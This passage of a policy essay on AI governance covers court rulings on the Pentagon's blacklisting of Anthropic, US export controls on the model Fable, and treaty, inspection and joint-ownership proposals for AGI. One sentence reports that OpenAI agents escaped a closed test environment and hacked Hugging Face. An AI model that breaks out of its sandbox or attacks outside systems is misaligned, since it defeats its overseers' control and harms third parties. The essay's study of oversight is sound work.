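In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models. That left the claim that the government could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin wrote that invoking national security was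 "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records both decisions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power"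 over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but do not let the government drive away Anthropic's other customers. That is close to the right line, because a government that can ruin a company for refusing a contract can get almost any terms it wants.

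### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June controls, the request to OpenAI and the August framework together amount to licensing, and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used a similar phrase, "de facto licensing regime".

OpenAI received only a request, but any developer that receives one now has to consider what happened to Anthropic, which turned down a request to withdraw Fable and received an order almost at once. Bove adds that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had strong reasons to avoid another quarrel with a government that could switch off its products.

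The charge of licensing is therefore mostly right about the release of leading closed models, but not about training runs, which the government did not restrict. In one respect, the process was also worse for developers than ordinary licensing, under which an applicant knows what it has to prove and can appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and officials had no deadline for answering.

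The security case for the June order is that the government had to act quickly. Fable had been public for three days when the government acted, and anyone who discovered the same technique could have been using it. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that it made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this position alongside Anthropic's. If officials believed Sacks's account, waiting through a month of hearings would have been reckless. An unnecessary ban deprives customers of a few weeks of service, whereas an attack on a power grid could kill people. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

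Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the danger, but it also reported that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the ban removed very little danger, since attackers could have used the other models.

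The ban was also poorly matched to the danger because it applied to foreigners. A security team at a bank in London lost its right to use Fable, while a criminal in Ohio would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

Officials could not have known all this on June 12, and a government should be able to act on incomplete evidence in an emergency. But a law could allow an immediate block that lapses after, say, two weeks unless officials give their reasons to a judge. Urgency also cannot explain why a framework that took two months to write was still secret two months after it was finished.

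### Legal authority and published rules

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such letters work for access to a model. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered everyone except American citizens and lawful residents.

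A more basic difficulty is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who use Fable receive only its answers over the internet, never the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside these rules. It could respond that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Rozenshtein suggests another defence, that an answer useful for building a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology.

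Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, but points out that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that relied on Fable, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the start-up's law firm. The department could therefore use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful.

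There is a reasonable case for keeping some rules secret, since a published list of hacking tests would show criminals what the government worries about and let developers train their models to pass. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and what a developer can do if it disagrees. The public had no official text of the June letter until Bloomberg published it, and nobody has published the August framework.

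### Equal treatment and appeal

Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic and presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. These facts make it reasonable to suspect a grudge. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a grudge, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to wait. But OpenAI's full launch was delayed by 12 days, while Anthropic lost a product people were already using. Without a published standard, nobody can tell whether the evidence justified this difference in treatment.

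The August framework also treats companies unequally because it seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release many of the best ones, so the review may miss the models that worry officials most. American developers of open models may not gain from the exemption, because customers may prefer a product the government has approved.

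Anthropic got its models back through negotiation rather than an appeal. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts review federal agencies, so a company has to rely on narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Litigation is also slow. In the Pentagon case, Lin's judgment came exactly six months after Trump's ban, and an AI model can be out of date by then. A right of appeal would need a deadline in days or weeks to be of much use.

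### Executive discretion and public decision

Trump won an election, and in the September 2026 poll 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. A defender of the administration could conclude from this that the officials who delayed two powerful models were doing what the public wanted, and that voters can punish them if they were not.

This defence has merit, since no democracy can hold a vote on every model. FDA officials approve drugs without asking voters, but they apply a standard that Congress wrote and must be able to defend their decisions in court. That makes drug approval a public decision carried out by officials. In June 2026, by contrast, officials chose both the standard and the outcome, and kept their reasons largely to themselves. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July, after the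 controls had ended, that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one. Voters can hardly judge officials on a framework they cannot read, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again.

Secrecy also makes favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. No evidence suggests this has happened, but the public would have no way of knowing if it had.

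Foreigners had even less say than Americans, because the order treated them as the danger. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Conner asks whether the August framework would allow a developer to share a model with another government. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on Fable lost it without warning, and Kenya's government could complain only to the officials who had given the order.

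The executive branch provided a check that the companies' own boards and outside evaluators had not. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, which shows that a government can stop a release against a developer's will. The order also gave the decision to people who did not stand to profit from selling the model. Both are gains for anyone who thinks companies should not decide alone. But a few officials had replaced a few executives, and the public had little more influence over the officials. Congress could correct much of this with a law that set standards, deadlines and appeals, as several of the bills before it try to do. Even a very good American law would give no vote to the roughly 96% of people at risk who live in other countries.

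## International oversight of the companies that build AGI

A licence from the US government would not give people in other countries any say in a training run that endangered them too. International law has dealt with smaller cases of cross-border harm. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held that Canada's permission for the smelter did not excuse the damage, and Canada had to pay for it. No tribunal could award damages after human extinction, so other countries would need a say in the decision before the training run began.

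One country's refusal to build AGI does not settle the matter either, because when governments decide separately, the most permissive one determines the risk for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

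Governments could respond by building AGI together. Several proposals instead leave the building to companies and have states oversee it jointly.

### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, and use seals and cameras to keep track of the material between visits.

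OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar authority for AI in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how one might operate. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI.

The agency would concentrate its monitoring on the largest data centres and training runs. It could start by comparing companies' published safety policies with what independent testers found. To look for undeclared training, an auditor could send mathematical puzzles to chips picked at random. A chip that didn't return a solution in time might be in use for a secret training run, and the auditor wouldn't need to see what it was computing. Eventually inspectors might visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Belfield expects progress to be slow,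 since the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections.

Critics of the comparison object that AI, as software, is much easier to hide than uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model is very physical. By 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce.

If the new agency copied the IAEA's voting rules, every member state would have one vote in a general conference, and a board of 35 states would make most of the important decisions by majority. When a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can tell it to comply and report it to the UN Security Council. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December, about four years after the site was revealed,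 which is long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

The procedure would fail at the last step against the United States or China, because each can veto Security Council sanctions. The IAEA rarely faces this problem because its full inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries that the IAEA mostly leaves alone. Although the agency could not stop a training run itself, a report proving that an American developer had hidden one would give Congress and foreign customers a reason to act.

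### Chips in exchange for inspection

Countries accept the IAEA's inspectors partly because of a bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to admit inspectors. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament.

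Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would offer countries a similar exchange, chips in return for accepting oversight. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the AI agency's standards. This would stop a country from attracting developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract money with low taxes.

The agreement would monitor chips through a registry that gives each one a unique identity. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would randomly check whether chips were where the registry listed them. A chip's location could also be checked by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must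 be within about 300 kilometres of the sender.

A few countries would have most of the power. The companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Belfield argues that only these countries need to participate actively in the agreement. After a breach, they would cut off the offender's supply until it complied again. The offender would keep its existing chips, but these would become obsolete within a few years.

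This penalty would work well against a country that imports its chips, but hardly at all against the United States, which hosts most of the frontier developers. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American companies, but Taiwan relies on American support against China, and the Netherlands is an American ally.

Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it separates countries that are allowed a dangerous technology from countries that are not. The NPT's record supports both its critics and its defenders. Only four more countries have acquired and kept nuclear weapons since shortly before it took effect, and three of those never joined. But more than 50 years later, all five recognised nuclear powers still have theirs. Countries that give up something definite in exchange for a vague promise may wait a long time for it to be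 kept, so a chips agreement should specify the benefits as exactly as the inspections.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would stop companies from building more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold for California's SB 53. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

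Within 120 days, each country would have to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Governments would look for hidden chips using satellites, power consumption data, sales records and informants.

An executive council would run the system. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every new measure. Either could also veto the technical body's decisions.

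A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the project, even in a country that had never signed. The council would review the attack only afterwards. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips first.

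The American and Chinese vetoes create a serious weakness. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, but only if the whole council approved. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own secret data centres. Each would have to rely on its own spies and the threat of acting alone to deal with the other's secret sites.

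### The Baruch Plan

Disagreement over vetoes helped defeat the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once international controls were working. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

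The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. It also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each side had good reasons. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, they would have had no protection against the Soviet Union's secret bomb project. The Soviets would have had to show their mines and factories to a rival that still had the bomb and might find an excuse to keep it, had they admitted inspectors first. Most UN members were also friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so without a veto the Soviet Union would usually have been outvoted. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

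A treaty on AGI would face the same dispute over who goes first. China would have to open its data centres while American export controls still denied it the best chips. The United States would have to stop while it was ahead, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up the American lead. They propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. That seems wise, because neither side would have to risk much by trusting the other to take the next step. The two countries would also start on more equal terms than in 1946, since both already have strong developers.

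The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise on vetoes. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The United States and China both belong, and neither can block an inspection alone. But an American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no member demanded a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

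### Whether inspectors could catch cheats

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about 100 weeks to perform 10^24. Someone cheating with too few chips to require registration would therefore be slow. Going faster would take more chips, and a larger number of chips is easier to detect.

Better algorithms would undermine this check. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years it would be 1/81 of what it was, and the 100 weeks would shrink to about nine days. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and chips. This restriction is the hardest part to enforce, because a handful of people with ordinary computers can do some of the research. Inspectors would interview researchers,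 and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but millions of people have a basic knowledge of the field.

Progress since 2025 has created another difficulty. Scher and colleagues designed their checks when it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that if models could, inspectors would have to watch how companies used them as well as what companies trained, which would require more intrusive methods. According to Amodei, models were already advancing AI research by the summer of 2026, so a treaty signed now would need those methods from the start, and it is unclear how well they would work.

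Inspectors need not catch every cheat, but the chance of catching one must be high if the prize is large. Suppose a government values successful cheating at G, and getting caught would cost it P. If the chance of getting caught is d, cheating pays on average whenever

(1 − d) × G > d × P,

that is, whenever d is below G/(G + P). If the prize is worth ten times the penalty, inspectors must catch at least 91% of cheats to deter a selfish government. But a government that expects superintelligence to kill its own people has no prize to win, and would need little deterring. How strict the inspections must be therefore depends a great deal on how dangerous the leaders think the technology is.

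### Sovereignty and the use of force

Governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors because they fear losing military or commercial secrets, and such fears can defeat an agreement. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they might lose trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

Belfield would limit visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors might examine only randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence sites. This would make a treaty easier to sign, but a government would also be most likely to cheat at those sites.

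The objection that international oversight infringes on national sovereignty is weak in principle. A country has a right to run its own affairs, but a training run that could kill people everywhere also concerns other countries.

The objection is much stronger against the use of force that the draft treaty permits. A country that never signed a treaty does not normally have to obey it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. A government might also bomb a rival's ordinary data centre and claim to have evidence of superintelligence. The draft forbids the seizure of territory and requires a public explanation, but the explanation would come after the data centre had been destroyed. And since bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, members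 could credibly threaten only weaker countries.

### Rivalry with China

In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares the AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. American and Chinese leaders are in a similar position, but no higher government can enforce a deal between them.

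Belfield thinks an AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of hostility between the two powers, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would be easier to set up, and allies could at least agree on standards. But with China outside it, the agency could not reassure American officials who oppose a slowdown because China might overtake the United States.

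People who distrust China can still support a treaty with it. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and each let the other's inspectors watch the gates of one of its missile factories. The treaty held for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. A treaty on AI would be harder to verify, but the United States and China would only need to believe that they would detect a large violation in time to respond.

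The United States could offer to relax its controls on chip exports in return for inspections. The offer will lose value as China's own chipmakers improve. Taiwan is a further complication because China claims it as its territory, and any system for tracking chips would have to include Taiwanese factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by a treaty without signing it, as it does with the NPT. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States.

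### What existed by late 2026

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

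In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had begun their AI dialogue and were establishing a direct channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. According to Martin, OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents in the summer of 2026, and they broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If agents like these got into a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt warning through the channel could stop it from retaliating.

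But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The announcements create no inspections, limits or penalties, and each government can decide what to report. Before the summit, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, listed mistrust among the main obstacles. Calls on a hotline may also go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

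The United Nations has created two bodies that include many more countries. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

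A few days later, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met for two days in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Global Issues previewed in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The panel can inform governments and the Dialogue lets them debate, but neither can inspect a company or order it to stop. The United States has opposed anything stronger. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

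The network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, is the closest thing to a technical inspectorate. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The institutes compare methods and test models together. Belfield hopes their shared methods will grow into an agency's standards, much as the IAEA's rules began with a few small reactors. But the network cannot require developers to hand over their models, and China did not join at the start.

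### A country with no developer

Malawi has no frontier developer and makes no advanced chips. Its people would get very different treatment under these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Malawi's vote | Malawi's information | Malawi's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with the IAEA's voting rules | One vote in the general conference and a chance of a board seat | The agency's reports | Help with skills and computing |
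| Secure Chips Agreement | Little influence, because the chip-producing countries control supply | Depends on what the registry shares | The right to buy advanced chips |
| Draft halt treaty | None on the council | Whatever the council or technical body shares | Protection from the risk, and continued use of existing AI |
| US–China dialogue | None | None guaranteed | A lower risk of conflict between the two |
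| UN panel and Dialogue | A voice in debate | The panel's public reports | Independent scientific advice |

The agency does best at giving countries a vote, though one vote per country gives Malawi's 22 million people as much weight in the conference as India's 1.4 billion. It does worst at stopping a dangerous project by a great power. The halt treaty would protect Malawians best if it worked, and for people who face a risk of extinction, protection may matter more than a vote. But they would depend entirely on the governments of the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's population, and China's citizens cannot vote their government out. Malawi could attend a review conference every three years and could recommend changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore those recommendations.

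Access to chips would do little for Malawi in the near future, because its power stations could supply only about a tenth of the electricity for a 5-gigawatt data centre. Help with medicines, schools or electricity would be more useful. But Malawi has little to trade for such help, and Lechuga López and Lara warn that an economy run by AGI might no longer need poor countries' workers or customers.

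Information would be easier to provide. Developing countries already negotiate on AI at the UN as a bloc of 134. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented that bloc, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN's AI panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy to keep its authority. With access to confidential test results, the panel could tell every government how dangerous the leading models were. Developers would object that secrets might leak, but the panel could publish its conclusions without the details that would help an attacker.

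A halt treaty could also give countries like Malawi a vote without letting any one of them block a decision. African states hold nine of the 41 seats on the Chemical Weapons Convention's council, each for two years at a time. If an AI council followed the same rule and all 54 African countries took equal turns, Malawi would have a vote for two years in every twelve.

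## Governments as owners and builders of AGI

Some proposals would have governments build AGI themselves, alone or together, because even an international council that could stop a training run would not own the finished model or decide whose instructions it followed. Public ownership could give people a share of the gains and a say in the project through one institution. It would also give control of the technology to governments, which already command armies.

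### A national project

The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a similar programme to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government could do this, without taking a position on whether it should. The president might not have to nationalise any company, because on a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the government could claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether this would work without Congress. Companies could still do much of the work, as in the 1940s, when the chemical firm DuPont built and ran plutonium reactors for its costs plus one dollar.

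A single government project would have a safety advantage. A company that pauses may lose to a rival that does not, whereas a government with the only project in the country could set one limit and stop when a model reached it. The government could also guard the model better, since companies may be unable to keep out a determined foreign state without its help. But foreigners would have no vote and no claim on the returns, and other powerful countries would have a stronger reason to start their own projects.

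### Allied projects and shared laboratories

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partners would begin with a pilot project and invest more if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at a few heavily guarded sites, and countries would join partly for access to advanced chips.

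Belfield favored an allied project partly because training runs might soon be too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. That reason looks weaker now. Investors paid about $94 billion for shares in Anthropic's offering in November 2026, so a company founded only in 2021 can raise sums that few governments would spend. Belfield's other reason, that an allied project would be more legitimate than one led by a company or a single state, does not depend on cost.

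Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on its council. CERN also publishes its results, but publishing an AI model that could help someone make a virus would be reckless. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from many countries, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent espionage. Such a laboratory might also be too slow to keep up with companies, and it would not stop them from competing with it.

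In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits, and anyone could still develop narrower systems. This monopoly would end the race to build advanced AI, but it would make who controls the laboratory far more important.

### How Intelsat divided votes and costs

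Governments have jointly owned a valuable new technology before, through Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and built the first global network of communications satellites. The research organisation Forethought studies how the world should handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model for AGI.

The founding terms appear in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each of 19 founding members had a quota, based on its expected use of the system. The quota set the member's votes, its share of the costs and its share of the satellites. A member needed a quota of 1.5% for its own seat on the governing committee, though smaller members could combine their quotas to reach that figure. The founders expected the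 system to cost $200 million:

| Member | Quota | Payment | Own seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | $122 million | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million | Yes |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million | Yes |
| Japan | 2% | $4 million | Yes |
| Ireland | 0.35% | $700,000 | No |
| Vatican City | 0.05% | $100,000 | No |

If the committee could not agree unanimously, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could settle them alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets and large contracts, a proposal needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 votes. Britain and France together could supply those additional votes, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5. If a deadlock over certain urgent matters lasted 60 days, the number of additional votes required fell to 8.5. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on those matters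 but not block it indefinitely. The other members could not pass a listed proposal against American wishes because they had only 39 votes in total.

The agreement also preserved the American majority as more countries joined. Later members could hold at most 17% of the quotas in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%.

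In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, took effect in 1973 and weakened the American position considerably. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much their country invested, and the other governors shared any excess equally. An important decision needed support from either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A separate assembly gave each country one vote, but it mostly made recommendations. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites from the start, lost that role by 1979.

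### A large investor and a poor state

Suppose governments set up an AGI company under the permanent Intelsat rules, which require each country's investment to match its share of the use. The company needs $1 trillion. The United States accounts for 60% of the use, while Malawi uses almost no AI. Malawi would get a share of 0.05%, the minimum that Intelsat's operating agreement sets for every member.

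Malawi would be too small for its own seat on the board, but five or more small investors from the same region could share a governor, whatever their combined investment. Each region could have two of these shared seats. If one were free, Malawi could join four neighbours with the same minimum share, giving the group 0.25% of the investment. On a board of 21 governors, the 20 percentage points above the American voting cap would be divided equally among the other 20 governors, adding one point to each governor's vote. The group would then have 1.25% of the vote, five times its share of the investment.

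The operating agreement kept investors' returns close to the cost of borrowing, plus an allowance for risk. With a return of 10% a year, the two countries would compare as follows:

| | United States | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $600 billion | $500 million |
| Votes on the board | 40% | A fifth of a group with 1.25% |
| Votes in the assembly | One | One |
| Yearly return | $60 billion | $50 million |
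| Yearly return per person | $176 | $2.27 |

The United States could block most decisions alone, because they would need two-thirds of the votes and the other governors would have only 60%. But 18 of the 21 governors could overrule it. $500 million is a lot for Malawi to pay for so little influence, since it is several per cent of the country's annual GDP.

Any gain above the permitted return would have gone to users through lower prices. Intelsat also had to charge everyone the same rate for the same service, which helped poor countries because when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. An AGI company with the same rule could not charge a Malawian clinic more because the clinic had no other supplier, but the clinic would still need enough money to pay the common price.

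### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make China more willing to join later. Companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic would do the technical work under contract. No member could train a model using more than 10^27 operations without the organisation's approval.

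The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders 15%, and later investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go free to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Half of it would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, Malawi would get

(5% ÷ 190) + (5% × 22 million ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ 0.04%.

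If the project made a profit of $100 billion, Malawi would receive about $40 million, or $1.80 per person, without having invested anything. Americans would receive $153 each. But a country would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board, and even India's free shares would be only about 0.9% of the total.

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which principles the AI must follow and when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text leaves out the second condition. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote them. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other countries 25%, which would give the United States 67.5% of the votes (52/77). Under the draft text, it could then make every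 major decision alone. America's partners should therefore insist on restoring the second condition, which would require six of the nine founders to agree.

Forethought concedes that the arrangement would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries real influence. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. That is more than twice the US population, but the group excludes Malawi, India and all of Latin America.

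Intelsat's history partly supports the claim that such a project is feasible. In the early 1960s the United States could have built the satellites alone. It chose an international system partly to win prestige in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and partly because the telephone company AT&T would otherwise probably have built a network that mainly served rich countries. The members signed the first agreement two years after Congress approved the plan, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969. Public ownership also changed the technology. AT&T favoured many satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations, while Intelsat used satellites that stay above one point on the earth and work with cheaper stations.

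Intelsat is an imperfect model for an AGI project, because a failed satellite harmed only its owners and customers. AGI would also matter far more to the armed forces than Intelsat did, since they already had separate satellite systems. In 1964 the allies could accept poor terms for a few years because they expected the American lead to shrink before the terms were renegotiated. Forethought's interim treaty could last until five years after AGI arrived, or until 2045 if that came first. If AGI made the United States much stronger by then, its partners would renegotiate from a weaker position than when they joined. They would do better to fix the final limits on American power at the start.

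### Open global investment

Bostrom would rather leave AGI to companies. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI under government rules, and people, funds and governments anywhere in the world can buy shares in them. The host government could still forbid a dangerous product or halt a company's development until the company met the government's safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

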